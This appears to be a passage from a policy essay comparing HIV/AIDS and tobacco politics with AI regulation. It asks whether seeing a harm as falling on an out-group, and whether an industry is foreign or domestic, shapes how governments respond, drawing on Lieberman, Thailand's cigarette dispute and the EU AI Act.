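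The history of HIV does not show whether people supported action because the danger was vivid or because it was shared. By the time Brazil passed its treatment law in 1996, its citizens had seen actors, singers and neighbours die of AIDS, so the danger was both. A fairer test for AI would keep the harm the same and change only the victims. For instance, researchers could tell some people that criminals use cloned voices to defraud everyone, tell others that criminals use them mainly to defraud the elderly, and then ask both groups about the same law.

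Warnings that AI could cause extinction do not seem to distract people from its other harms, although some critics feared they would. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about this danger made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation.

### Children, women and identifiable victims

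Legislators have moved quickly on some AI harms that fall on particular groups. Several American families sued the makers of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, after their teenage children died by suicide. Character.AI, one of the largest makers, then barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. In October 2025 California adopted the first American state law on companion chatbots, with special protections for minors.

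Women and girls are the main targets of "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In December 2026, the European Commission announced that a ban on such apps had begun to apply across the European Union. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, was part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act, as the National Law Review had explained in July. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. European lawmakers tightened the rules on a harm to an identifiable group while delaying rules that would have protected a much larger and vaguer one.

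Women and children are not an out-group in Lieberman's sense, so this result may not contradict the shared-risk view, although it looks like the reverse of what that view predicts. Most voters are women or have daughters, sisters or partners, and few people blame a child for talking to a chatbot. Similarly, in the Covid experiments, white Americans who felt warmly towards Black Americans wanted more action after learning who was dying. Naming a group may increase support when the audience identifies or at least sympathises with its members, and reduce support when the audience sees them as outsiders. If so, action on a harm could win broad support even when the harm does not threaten everybody.

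These laws also have other explanations. Nudification apps have few respectable defenders, and banning them costs most technology companies very little, whereas rules on high-risk systems would affect employers and software firms across Europe. The theory of organised interests would therefore also have predicted that the ban would come first. Governments also sometimes act without a visible victim. Two weeks before the chatbot law, California adopted a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

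A related pattern is the identifiable victim effect, in which people give more to help one named person than to help many anonymous ones. A 2016 review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled earlier experiments and found a small average effect, with a correlation of 0.05. A large later attempt to repeat one of the best-known studies found no effect. These findings give little reason to think that a picture of one victim changes many minds by itself. A sad story may matter more in politics than in a charity appeal, because a bereaved parent can give evidence to a committee and attract reporters.

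### Job loss by occupation

Job loss seems well suited to testing the effect of naming the group at risk, because AI threatens some occupations much sooner than others. Researchers could tell some people that AI endangers the jobs of translators or call-centre workers, and tell others that it endangers everyone's jobs. Most experiments so far have instead tested whether learning about automation in general changes people's politics.

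Baobao Zhang, in *No Rage Against the Machines*, reported three experiments that told American workers about the present and future effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their preferences on welfare, immigration or trade. Aina Gallego and colleagues, in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed workers in Spain and found little evidence that those at greater risk wanted more compensation from the state. Workers who worried about losing their jobs to technology were more likely to want governments to slow it down.

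Both studies suggest that people who feel exposed to a danger don't automatically demand the policies that experts associate with it. A worker whose job is threatened may want the government to block the technology and care little about retraining. Both studies predate the spread of chatbots into office work, and neither tested how workers in secure jobs react when they hear that AI threatens another occupation. The shared-risk view depends on that reaction. Lawyers who learn that AI is replacing call-centre staff may feel safe, as healthy people did when they heard that Covid mostly killed the old and sick, or they may wonder whether they are next.

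### AI as the out-group

AI might also make a danger feel shared by becoming the out-group, as a rival nation is supposed to. People who compare themselves with machines may notice how much they have in common with other people. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray tested this idea in six studies with a total of 3,312 participants, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020).

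In the first study, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human out-groups. In the next studies, participants who were reminded of the growing number of robots at work expressed less prejudice, were more willing to accept members of other racial and religious groups as leaders or relatives, and divided wages more equally between groups in an economic simulation. The last two studies suggested that the reminder worked by strengthening people's sense of belonging to a single human group, which the paper calls "panhumanism".

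Other research found the opposite. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz analysed surveys from the United States and Europe going back to 1986 and found that people who worried more about automation tended to have more negative attitudes towards immigrants. In one of their experiments, participants planning layoffs discriminated more against immigrants when the layoffs were due to automation.

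The two sets of results may differ because people were thinking about different things. A reminder that robots are unlike all humans can make a neighbour's religion seem unimportant, but people who fear for their jobs may see an immigrant as one more competitor for scarce work. Workers facing AI are more likely to be worrying about their jobs than about how robots differ from humans. Jackson, Castelo and Gray also observed greater unity in how people felt about one another, but their studies did not test whether this made anyone want stricter rules for AI.

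## Do ethnic divisions explain how countries responded to HIV?

Lieberman tested whether ethnic divisions affect what governments do, and not only what people say in surveys, by comparing more than seventy developing countries, first in a 2007 article and then in *Boundaries of Contagion*. He concluded that governments had generally done less about AIDS where ethnic divisions were stronger.

Brazil, South Africa and India may each have had their own reasons for acting early or late. Those reasons matter less in a statistical comparison of seventy countries, which also lets a researcher compare countries with similar incomes and infection rates. But such a comparison reduces each country to a few numbers, so its value depends heavily on how well those numbers measure the factors in the theory.

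### Measuring policy and division

*Conceptual and methodological challenges to measuring political commitment to respond to HIV* explains that Lieberman judged governments by the share of resources they gave to AIDS, which he considered more objective than their leaders' speeches or reputations. He also looked at how closely their policies followed the standards of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations AIDS programme, which he called the "Geneva Consensus".

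Measuring policies rather than infection rates makes sense because the two can change independently. Infections fell in Zimbabwe, Kenya and Haiti although their governments had no great reputation for fighting AIDS, while Botswana built a good treatment programme but had much less success with prevention. However, the Geneva standards include respect for the rights of people with HIV, so a government that locked them up would score badly even if it acted early and spent heavily. Lieberman's results therefore cannot show whether divided countries tended to neglect the epidemic or to respond with coercion.

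Ethnic division is even harder to measure. The usual index, fractionalisation, is the probability that two people picked at random from a country belong to different groups. It is 0 if everybody belongs to one group, 0.5 if there are two equal groups, and 0.9 if there are ten equal groups. The index measures diversity, which Lieberman says does no harm in itself, but not how much people care about their differences. Before the genocide of 1994, about 85% of Rwandans were Hutu and 14% Tutsi, which gives a low score of about 0.26, although identity cards recorded each person's group and the division was deadly. Tanzania has more than a hundred ethnic groups and scores far higher, but ethnicity has played a fairly small part in its politics.

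Lieberman and Singh (2012) later studied how states build ethnic categories into their institutions. They treated a country's mix of languages, religions and physical appearance as largely an accident of where its borders fell. They argued that the state's rules, many dating from colonial times, then made these differences more or less important to people. They predicted much the same effect whether the rules were meant to dominate a group or to accommodate it. On this view, India's reserved seats for the lowest castes could strengthen caste boundaries even though the seats are meant to help those castes.

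### How much slower are divided countries?

A later study gives an idea of the size of the effect. *Drivers of Health Policy Adoption* (Kavanagh, Parish and Gupta, 2021) examined how quickly 104 countries changed their rules on when to start HIV treatment. Doctors once waited until a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell to 200 per cubic millimetre of blood, compared with 500 to 1,600 in a healthy adult. As evidence for earlier treatment accumulated, the WHO recommended starting at 350 in 2009, at 500 in 2013, and at any count in 2015. Some countries made these changes years before the WHO did, and others years after.

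Countries with higher fractionalisation were slower to adopt new standards. In the main model, a country at the top of the scale was about half as likely to adopt a new standard in any given month as a country at the bottom. Suppose these chances stay constant and half of the countries with a single ethnic group adopt a standard within a year. It would then take nearly two years for half of the most diverse countries to adopt it. Few pairs of countries differ that much. A more typical difference, such as the one between Pakistan and Zambia, would add only about two months.

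Two months is a small delay for a single change in the guidelines, though it could lead to many deaths in a country with a large epidemic. The estimate is also uncertain. It weakened when Kavanagh and colleagues added a measure of democracy, and all the factors in the model together explained only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Kavanagh and colleagues also interviewed 25 people who had helped write guidelines, in about a dozen countries. They classed Brazil as an early adopter and South Africa and India as late ones, which matches Lieberman's account of all three. But Malawi, which is poor and ethnically diverse, was also early, and so was the United States. Swaziland (now Eswatini) was late, although nearly all its people are Swazi.

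Another possible explanation is how political power is divided. Veto points are the places in a political system where somebody can block a decision, such as a second chamber of parliament or a coalition partner. Countries with the most veto points adopted new standards at least twice as fast as those with the fewest, although one might expect veto points to slow a government down. Kavanagh and colleagues suggest that divided power gives unpopular minorities more places to apply pressure. In Swaziland, where the king holds most of the power, the finance ministry raised questions about the new policy and few people outside the government pushed back.

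This result supports Joshua Busby's view of Mbeki as an unchecked leader, but it does not conflict with Lieberman's theory. In the same statistical model, veto points and fractionalisation were each associated with the speed of adoption after adjusting for the other.

### Objections to the theory

In December 2011 the journal Perspectives on Politics published a symposium on Lieberman's book, *Ethnicity and the Politics of AIDS* (2011). Macartan Humphreys, whose contribution Duck of Minerva quotes, found it puzzling that the theory should apply to South Africa, where the most affected group was in power.

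The same problem affects the comparison between countries. An index of ethnic division gives a country the same score whether the disease is most common in a powerless minority or in the governing group. Lieberman can explain inaction by indifference in the first case and by shame in the second. But a theory that predicts inaction in both cases is harder to refute, unless a researcher can observe which motive led to the inaction.

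Eduardo Gómez objected in the same symposium that Lieberman had dismissed political leadership too easily. He credited much of Brazil's progress to Fernando Henrique Cardoso, president from 1995, and officials who served under him. Gómez is probably right that leaders matter, but this does not necessarily undermine the statistics. If good and bad leaders appear at random, they add noise to the pattern across countries without creating a false link between ethnic division and weak policy. If divided countries are more likely to choose leaders who neglect AIDS, then leadership is one way division affects policy.

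A more serious problem would be a common cause of both strong ethnic boundaries and weak health policy. For example, a colonial government that sorted its subjects into tribes may also have built few clinics outside the capital. Geography can also distort comparisons between countries. *From population to HIV*, a study of sub-Saharan Africa, found that new infections fell less in former British colonies. It attributes this mainly to location, because most of those countries are in the south and east of the continent, where the epidemic was worst.

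Reverse causation is less of a concern, because the ethnic groups existed long before AIDS was identified in 1981. AIDS policy might have hardened the boundaries between them, for instance if officials kept publishing infection rates by group, but probably not enough to explain a pattern across seventy countries.

The mechanism is the greatest uncertainty. Lieberman's theory is about blame and perceived exposure, which national statistics don't measure. Economists who linked diversity to worse public services offered other explanations, such as the difficulty of coordinating groups that speak different languages or distrust each other. These could explain slow AIDS policy even if nobody thought of AIDS as another group's disease.

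The treatment guidelines illustrate the problem, because voters seldom hear about CD4 thresholds. Small committees of specialists discussed them in most of the countries where Kavanagh and colleagues held interviews. Voters who felt safe from HIV are unlikely to have slowed these committees directly. Officials may have given low priority to a disease they associated with outsiders, or the country may have been slow at everything. aidsmap's *Why are some countries slow to implement HIV treatment guidelines?* reports that Kavanagh advised using a variety of messengers who could reach different ethnic, linguistic and social groups. That would help with distrust as much as with blame.

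Comparing AIDS with a disease that carries little shame, such as measles, is one way to separate the explanations. If divided countries are equally slow to vaccinate children against measles, poor coordination is the better explanation, but if they are slow only on AIDS, blame and shame are more likely. The case studies and survey experiments give more direct evidence of how people thought about the disease, but only for a few countries.

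### International pressure and the size of the epidemic

Many governments passed their first AIDS laws after the WHO began to urge them to. Clark (2012), in *Multilateral, regional, and national determinants of policy adoption*, studied the timing of these laws in 133 countries from 1980 to 1993. He used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a country will act in a given year if it has not already acted. He sorted countries into three categories: those that had taken no action, those that had recognised AIDS by reporting cases or requiring doctors to report them, and those that had mobilised by passing laws to prevent its spread.

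The table shows his results for 96 developing countries. Each figure is a multiplier on the odds of reaching a stage rather than taking no action.

| Circumstance | Recognition | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO's AIDS programme exists (from 1986) | 3.2 | 16 |
| Country reports its first AIDS case that year | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| About 2.7 times as much aid from development banks | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| About 2.7 times as many AIDS deaths | 1.6 | 1.5 |
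| One point more democratic on a 21-point scale | 1.08 | No clear effect |

The figure of 16 for the WHO's programme is weaker evidence than it seems, because the programme began for every country at the same time. Its apparent effect therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed around 1986, such as the spread of the blood test introduced the year before. Clark adjusted for a steady trend over time, but that would not remove the effect of a sudden change. The effect of the first case is also partly a matter of definition, because a country that reported no cases counted as having taken no action. The result for aid is more persuasive because aid differed between countries in the same year, although a government that wanted to act may have found it easier to attract loans.

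Clark did not measure ethnic division, so his results do not contradict Lieberman's. An outside organisation can push all governments in the same direction while ethnically divided countries still lag. His data on deaths were also poor. Spain had more reported AIDS deaths than South Africa, and governments that wanted to fight the disease were probably better at counting its victims.

The size of the epidemic seems to have mattered less once treatment was available. In the study by Kavanagh and colleagues, each additional percentage point in the HIV infection rate was associated with adopting a guideline about 2% faster, and the effect nearly disappeared when the worst-affected tenth of countries was excluded. None of their interviewees recalled considering the national infection rate. Wealth also made little difference. Officials in poorer countries worried about money, but mostly about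 whether donors would pay for more treatment in the near future rather than whether treating people earlier was good value.

Existing family planning organisations may also have helped countries respond to HIV. *From population to HIV* compared African countries with and without an official population policy, which usually came with family planning services. It predicted that in countries with a policy, antiretroviral drugs would reach 13.3 percentage points more of the people who needed them, and drugs to protect newborns would reach 18.7 points more of the mothers who needed them. Staff who already handed out contraceptives could presumably take on HIV work more easily. Alternatively, competent governments may tend to have both kinds of programme.

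### Democracy in divided countries

Researchers disagree about whether democracy improved AIDS policy. Coopamah (2009), in *Understanding State Responses to the HIV/AIDS Crisis in Sub-Saharan Africa*, examined 29 countries and found that democratic institutions encouraged strong action in certain circumstances, but that governments came to act strongly in several ways. In Botswana, an active civil society and competition between politicians helped. Kavanagh and colleagues found no significant effect of democracy on treatment guidelines. Thailand's guidelines process worked efficiently even under a military government.

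These findings are compatible if democracy works well only where voters can hold a government to account. Kakietek (2011) argues in *Germs and Governments* that poorly informed citizens, ethnic polarisation, and distrust of politicians' promises weaken this accountability. A politician who can count on votes from one ethnic group has less need to win them with good clinics.

Kakietek compared two Caribbean democracies, Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago. Both became independent from Britain in the 1960s, kept British-style parliaments and had similar rates of HIV. Most people in Barbados are of African descent, while politics in Trinidad and Tobago has long been split between voters of African and Indian descent. In 2007 Barbados spent more than twice as much on AIDS as Trinidad and Tobago. It was treating more than 95% of people with advanced infection, compared with 49% in Trinidad and Tobago.

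The comparison supports Lieberman's view that division inside a democracy can weaken its response, but through a different mechanism. Division could have weakened Trinidad's response if people voted for their own group's party however badly it handled AIDS, even if they didn't see AIDS as the other group's disease. Barbados is also much smaller than Trinidad. Its prime minister, Owen Arthur, called AIDS "the greatest single threat to human security", so Gómez could cite Barbados as evidence that leadership shaped the response.

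Most of these explanations are compatible with Lieberman's. Donors and existing clinics affect what a government can do, while ethnic division may affect what it wants to do and how much its voters punish it for failing. Competing explanations, such as poor coordination or a shared colonial history, would produce the same pattern without blame or shame. There is fairly good evidence that divided countries acted more slowly, but much weaker evidence that they did so because people saw AIDS as somebody else's problem.

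### Neglect and exclusion in the United States

None of these studies tests whether governments that associate a disease with an out-group tend to ignore it or to use force against the people who have it. Clark even counted laws meant only to keep AIDS out of a country as no action. The United States both ignored AIDS and used force against people who had it.

In the autumn of 1982, seven people around Chicago died after taking Tylenol painkillers that somebody had laced with cyanide. Within six weeks, federal regulators required tamper-resistant packaging for such medicines. By then AIDS had killed more than 200 Americans, most of them gay men or people who injected drugs, and the federal government had done little. The contrast is often cited as evidence of prejudice, and anyone who took painkillers could imagine being poisoned. But the poisonings also had an obvious cause and a cheap remedy,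 whereas scientists had not yet found the virus that causes AIDS.

Over the next few years, the government could less easily plead ignorance. President Reagan did not give his first major speech on AIDS until May 1987, when the disease had already killed more than 20,000 Americans. Researchers often cite his silence as a sign of weak commitment. But federal spending on AIDS grew from about $8 million in 1982 to about $1.6 billion in 1988, partly because Congress repeatedly voted for more than the administration requested. The money came with restrictions. In October 1987 the Senate voted 94 to 2 to bar federal funding for AIDS education that might encourage homosexual activity, which made it harder to give gay men frank advice about safer sex.

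Governments used coercion mainly against people with little political power. Chávez describes how American authorities used quarantine and immigration bans against HIV. In June 1987 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to add the virus to the list of diseases that kept foreigners out. Health officials tried to remove HIV from the list in 1991, but Congress wrote the ban into law in 1993, and it stayed in force until January 2010. In the early 1990s the government held more than 200 Haitian refugees with HIV behind barbed wire at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, although it had found that most of them had a credible case for asylum. A federal judge ordered their release in 1993.

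Citizens fared better than foreigners at the border. In a Los Angeles Times poll in December 1985, about half of Americans favoured quarantine for people with AIDS. Less than a year later, Californians voted 71% to 29% against a proposal that could have led to quarantine. Doctors, gay organisations and leading politicians from both parties had campaigned against it. Foreigners had no vote and few such allies. This fits Schneider and Ingram's argument that officials find it easiest to punish groups that are unpopular and weak. It also suggests that hostility towards a group does not lead to coercion if the group is well organised.

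The best-known American AIDS law is named after Ryan White, a boy from Indiana with haemophilia who caught HIV from a blood product. His school barred him from attending in 1985, and he became famous during the legal fight to return. He died in April 1990, and in August Congress passed the Ryan White Act, which paid for the care of people with HIV who could not afford it. The Senate approved it by 95 votes to 4, after more than 100,000 Americans had died of AIDS.

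White's story made it easier to vote for the law because few people could blame him for his illness. He and his mother disliked the idea that he was more innocent than other patients. Most of the people the law helped were adults who had caught HIV through sex or drug use, so sympathy for White may have brought lasting benefits to people whom legislators would have been less willing to help directly. *Conceptual and methodological challenges to measuring political commitment to respond to HIV* notes that the structures and expectations the law created have made it hard to reverse.

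The name was only part of the explanation. Cities such as New York and San Francisco were struggling to pay for care and wanted federal money, and activists had spent years demanding it.

The same law also required states, as a condition of some grants, to certify that they could prosecute people who knowingly exposed others to HIV. Some states already had such laws, and by 2011 about two-thirds had at least one criminal law specific to HIV. Many of these laws covered acts that carry little or no risk of passing on the virus, such as spitting. Congress had treated some people with HIV as victims who deserved care and others as offenders who deserved prison, although the same person could be both.

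### Coercion in Cuba and Europe

Cuba responded earlier and more harshly than almost any other country. In 1986 it began testing much of the population and sending everyone who had HIV to live in sanatoriums. Residents kept their salaries and had good food and medical care, but at first they could leave only with permission. From 1993, Cuba let many of them go home. Its infection rate stayed among the lowest in the world, but Cuba also had little injected drug use and few foreign visitors in those years, so it is unclear how much the quarantine contributed.

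Many of the first Cubans to test positive were heterosexual men who had served in Africa as soldiers or aid workers. The government regarded such people as heroes, so hostility to an out-group cannot be the main reason for the quarantine. Cuba had a powerful public health system accustomed to screening whole populations, and a one-party state that could enforce its decisions. Prejudice may have made life harder for the gay men who later made up most of those quarantined, but the policy was already in place by then.

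The historian Peter Baldwin found a similar role for institutions in *Disease and Democracy* (2005), his study of how rich democracies handled AIDS. He separated coercive measures, such as quarantine and forced treatment, from voluntary ones, such as education and counselling, without assuming that either showed greater commitment. Gay men were among the first and largest groups of patients in nearly all these countries, yet policies differed widely. Baldwin argued that governments tended to return to the methods they had used against earlier diseases such as cholera and syphilis.

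Sweden, his most surprising case, had a reputation for sexual tolerance, but it treated HIV as a venereal disease from 1985, required people who had it to tell their sexual partners, and allowed the authorities to detain those who broke the rules. Sweden had controlled syphilis by similar means for generations. Britain passed laws in the 1860s that forced women suspected of prostitution to undergo medical examinations, but it repealed them in 1886 after a long campaign and later set up confidential, voluntary clinics. In 1987 its government sent every household a leaflet about AIDS and avoided compulsion almost entirely.

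Ethnic boundaries do not explain this contrast well, since Sweden was less ethnically diverse than Britain. Tradition is also only a partial explanation. In 1987 Bavaria introduced compulsory tests for prisoners, suspected prostitutes and some foreigners who wanted to settle there, while West Germany's federal government relied on education. Bavaria's conservative leaders wanted to look tough, and their choices mattered more than tradition.

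These cases suggest that seeing a disease as an out-group's problem does not always lead to coercion and is not necessary for it. This view seems to affect whom a government coerces more than whether it coerces anyone. Sweden's rules applied to anyone with HIV, whereas Bavaria and the United States singled out foreigners.

### Divisions within a group

People at risk may also lack support from leaders of their own ethnic group. In *The Boundaries of Blackness* (1999), the political scientist Cathy Cohen asked why Black American leaders were slow to respond to AIDS. In 1986 federal researchers reported that Black people made up about 12% of the US population but a quarter of AIDS cases. National civil rights organisations and many Black churches had long campaigned against other inequalities in health, but they gave AIDS little attention for years.

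Cohen distinguished issues that Black Americans saw as affecting all of them, such as job discrimination, from issues that seemed to affect only some of them. AIDS seemed to affect only some because the people most at risk were gay men, drug users and their partners. Leaders who had worked hard to show white Americans that Black people were respectable feared that people in these groups would damage the reputation of Black Americans as a whole. Many therefore distanced themselves from the issue, and some organisations provided services to people with AIDS without demanding that the government do more.

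This is close to the shame that Lieberman describes, but the important boundary lay inside the racial group. Black leaders could accept that AIDS was killing Black people and still regard those who were dying as less deserving members of the community. Indexes of ethnic division would not measure this boundary, because they count all Black Americans as one group.

The leaders also had motives other than shame. When New York City began a small trial in 1988 that gave drug users clean needles, several prominent Black politicians and clergy opposed it, and David Dinkins, the city's first Black mayor, closed it in 1990. The opponents argued that free needles would encourage drug use in neighbourhoods that heroin and crack had already devastated, and that the city should pay for treatment instead. Many Black Americans also had good reason to distrust public health officials, who had left hundreds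 of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis until 1972 to study the disease. Dinkins accepted needle exchange in 1992, after research in Connecticut indicated that it reduced infections.

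## Does it matter whether the industry is foreign or domestic?

American politicians found it easier to exclude foreigners with HIV than to quarantine citizens, partly because foreigners could not vote. A foreign company is in a somewhat similar position. It can hire lobbyists, but most of its workers and shareholders live elsewhere, so a government that restricts it harms few of its own voters. Those voters may also resent a foreign company more readily than a local one.

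Domestic companies are a better test than foreign ones of whether public blame or organised interests drive regulation, because either would lead to strict rules for foreign companies. If blame drives regulation, a government would restrict a harmful domestic industry about as firmly as a foreign one, whereas if interests do, it would protect a company that employs its citizens and provides it with revenue. State-owned companies are the extreme case, because the government that regulates them also owns them.

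### Thailand's cigarette dispute

British American Tobacco began working in Thailand shortly before the Second World War and had to sell its factory to the Thai government during the war. A 1943 law gave the new Thailand Tobacco Monopoly, under the finance ministry, the sole right to make and import cigarettes. In *Thailand*, Vateesatokit, Hughes and Ritthphakdee describe the monopoly as an inefficient government department that made poor cigarettes and did nothing to raise demand. Smoking rates fell in the 1970s and 1980s without an organised campaign against tobacco. All three writers worked for Thailand's main anti-smoking group, so they know the events well but are not neutral.

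In 1985 foreign tobacco companies began to advertise heavily in Thailand, although they could not yet legally sell cigarettes there. The Thai tobacco monopoly, which had never advertised, began advertising to compete with them. Campaigners organised in 1986 to stop the advertising, and in February 1989 the government banned cigarette advertising.

American exporters then asked the US Trade Representative for help. In May 1989 that office took up their case under section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows the United States to retaliate against countries it thinks trade unfairly. Thailand said $166 million of its exports were at risk. It also accused the Americans of demanding a right to advertise that the Thai monopoly did not have. The Americans denied this.

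Thai interests were divided over cigarette imports. The monopoly, its union and the tobacco growers opposed them because they feared competition, and health campaigners because they feared more smoking. The finance ministry expected imports to bring in another 800 million baht (about $30 million) a year, and companies that exported other goods to America wanted to avoid retaliation. National pride helped the opponents, who could present the dispute as a foreign power forcing cigarettes on Thais.

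When talks with Thailand failed, the United States took the dispute to a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. The panel's report, GATT's *Thailand* (1990), records Thailand's argument that competition would bring cleverer marketing and perhaps lower prices, which would increase smoking, especially among women and the young. WHO officials agreed, because smoking had risen in Latin American and Asian countries that opened their markets. But they found no scientific evidence for Thailand's claim that American cigarettes might be more harmful than Thai ones.

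The United States replied that smokers would mostly switch brands and that Thailand was protecting a business. The monopoly's sales had grown by 7.4% in 1988, and it had ordered machines that the Americans said could make another 10 billion cigarettes a year, equal to about a third of its 1987 output. Thailand answered that the new machines only replaced worn-out ones. It admitted that the monopoly had delayed printing health warnings and tried to weaken two of them.

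The panel accepted that smoking was a serious danger and that governments could put health before trade. But it would consider an import ban "necessary" only if Thailand had no reasonable alternative that broke the trade rules less. Thailand could instead require ingredient disclosure, ban harmful ingredients, prohibit advertising, raise taxes, or use the monopoly to limit total supply, provided it treated Thai and foreign cigarettes alike. The panel would even have allowed an advertising ban that favoured established Thai brands, because letting newcomers advertise might increase smoking.

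The import ban had combined two motives, fighting smoking and protecting Thailand's own tobacco monopoly. After this ruling, Thailand could still fight smoking, but any new law would have to apply to the monopoly too. According to the *Thailand Cigarettes Agreement*, Thailand stopped banning imports on 9 October 1990.

In March 1992 Thailand's parliament passed two of the strictest tobacco laws in the world. They banned all cigarette advertising, free samples, vending machines and sales to under-18s, required large warnings on packets, made companies tell the health ministry what was in their cigarettes, and restricted smoking in public buildings. Charoenca, Mock and colleagues think that public resentment of the foreign companies gave campaigners the leverage to push these laws through quickly (*Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand*, 2012), and Vateesatokit and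 his co-authors agree.

A military coup in February 1991 also helped the law. The unelected cabinet that replaced the elected government included a founder of the anti-smoking group as deputy health minister, and with normal politics suspended, the companies had fewer ways to obstruct a bill. The cabinet still nearly dropped the advertising ban and the disclosure rule. It kept them largely because campaigners could show that the United States and Canada had taken similar steps, so the law benefited from American example as well as from anger at American pressure.

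Foreign companies did well in the open market. *A multi-country analysis of transnational tobacco companies' market share* reports that Philip Morris International grew from no sales in 1991 to half of all sales in 2019, when it overtook the monopoly. Yet Charoenca and colleagues report that smoking among men fell from 59.3% in 1991 to 45.6% in 2009. Among women it stayed at around 3%, although it was rising among younger women. The American prediction that smokers would mainly change brands was roughly right, at least under laws that the American companies had tried to block.

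Thailand later adopted policies that hurt its own tobacco company, which resentment of foreigners does not explain. The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025) reports that the state firm's sales halved between 2013 and 2022, partly because of higher taxes, plain packets and graphic warnings. One reason Thailand adopted such policies is that it keeps the company off the committee that sets tobacco policy. Another is that the state's interest as a tax collector can differ from its interest as an owner. When the government raised the cigarette tax in the 1990s, the monopoly sold less but the treasury collected more.

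### When the state owns the producer

By The Examination's count, at least 17 countries and Taiwan own all or part of a tobacco company. These companies make more than half of the world's cigarettes, and China's monopoly alone makes nearly half.

China promised a national ban on indoor smoking when it joined the WHO's tobacco treaty, but has never passed one. According to a separate report by The Examination, the tobacco monopoly has also fought cities that tried to introduce their own bans, though Beijing and Shanghai did so anyway. The monopoly has a seat on the committee that sets tobacco policy, and the government let it weaken the treaty's Chinese translation. The ministry that oversees the monopoly also leads the treaty's implementation, and the health ministry has much less influence.

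The South China Morning Post reports that the profits and taxes of China's tobacco industry reached a record 1.65 trillion yuan (about $243 billion) in 2025, more than four times the profit of the country's largest bank. The government last raised its cigarette consumption tax in 2015. But researchers at a Beijing university concluded that tobacco does the economy more harm than good. If they are right, the government is protecting the income of particular ministries and provinces at the expense of the country as a whole, as a theory of organised interests would predict. The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index (2025) reports that local governments lost enthusiasm for tobacco rules after the pandemic because they needed the revenue.

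Japan is a milder case. Its government owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, and a 1984 law makes the finance ministry responsible for the industry's sound development. In 2017 the health ministry proposed an indoor smoking ban that would have exempted only very small bars. Governing-party politicians objected, and parliament's 2018 law exempted about half of all restaurants. Murphy and Crossley (2019), in *Smoking cessation*, conclude that state tobacco interests in China and Japan conflict with their treaty commitments. The share of Japanese adults who smoke has nevertheless fallen to about one in six.

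Laos shows that a government may protect a foreign company if powerful people at home profit from it. In 2001 its insolvent state tobacco monopoly formed a joint venture with Britain's Imperial Tobacco, now Imperial Brands. The Examination found that the deal capped cigarette taxes and secretly sent millions of dollars to a relative of one of the country's leaders. Imperial says it follows all applicable compliance standards. Laos had a foreign company to blame, as Thailand did, but its tobacco controls are modest.

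Researchers disagree about what a government should do with a tobacco company it owns. Some think the government should sell, because an owner will always hesitate to discourage smoking. Others think the conflict depends on how a government divides responsibility. They contrast China, where one ministry is responsible for both the tobacco industry and reducing smoking, with Thailand, where a committee led by the health ministry excludes people with a stake in tobacco. A more radical idea is to order the state company to reduce smoking. Scott Hogg, a doctor who co-wrote one of the few papers on the subject, told The Examination that a government might be able to use its control of the industry to improve health.

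Selling state tobacco monopolies has a poor record. Cigarette consumption rose sharply in several former Soviet countries that did so without effective tobacco laws, because private owners advertised and sold more energetically. The best precedent for the radical idea of using a state monopoly to reduce smoking comes from alcohol. State shops in Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden limit opening hours and offer no discounts, and people there drink less than the European Union average. But those countries set up their monopolies to restrain drinking, whereas most governments entered the tobacco business to raise money. Vietnam capped the tobacco leaf grown for its own smokers in 2007 while investing in production for export, which suggests that states find it hard to give up a profitable business.

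State ownership of tobacco companies is probably not the main reason some countries regulate tobacco less strictly than others. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* partly attributes the 11 years Ethiopia took to pass its tobacco law to state ownership, but the United States has no state tobacco company and has never ratified the WHO tobacco treaty.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, compared 30 countries. Those with more industry interference tended to have weaker tobacco controls. An extra ten points on a 100-point interference scale went with a policy score about 0.9 points lower, on a scale from 6 to 29. They found no significant link among countries where the state owned the tobacco company or was a major shareholder. Perhaps a company has less need to lobby a government that owns it,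 but there were too few of these countries to tell.

### Europe's AI law and American companies

The European Union's AI Act affects American companies more than any others, because they make most of the leading models. In his Paris speech, Vice President Vance complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. Abiri notes that the US government has also pressed its allies to adopt lighter rules.

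The EU's stated reasons for its AI Act have nothing to do with companies' nationality. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, it said it wanted to protect safety and fundamental rights, give investors legal certainty, and prevent member states from passing 27 different laws. The act applies to anyone who supplies AI in the EU, wherever they are based. The Commission could hardly have designed it to punish American chatbot makers, because the proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT and dealt mainly with uses such as hiring and credit scoring, in which many European firms are involved.

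Nationality became more important once legislators turned to general-purpose models, the large systems, adaptable to many tasks, that run chatbots. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on their developers. Two European companies became prominent around that time: Mistral, which former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, a German company that announced a funding round of more than $500 million in November.

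That month, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They argued that the danger came from how people used AI, not from the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. They wanted developers of general-purpose models to follow a mandatory code of conduct and publish basic information about each model, but to face no penalties at first. They opposed "un-tested norms" and said Europe needed rules that would let its own companies emerge and compete.

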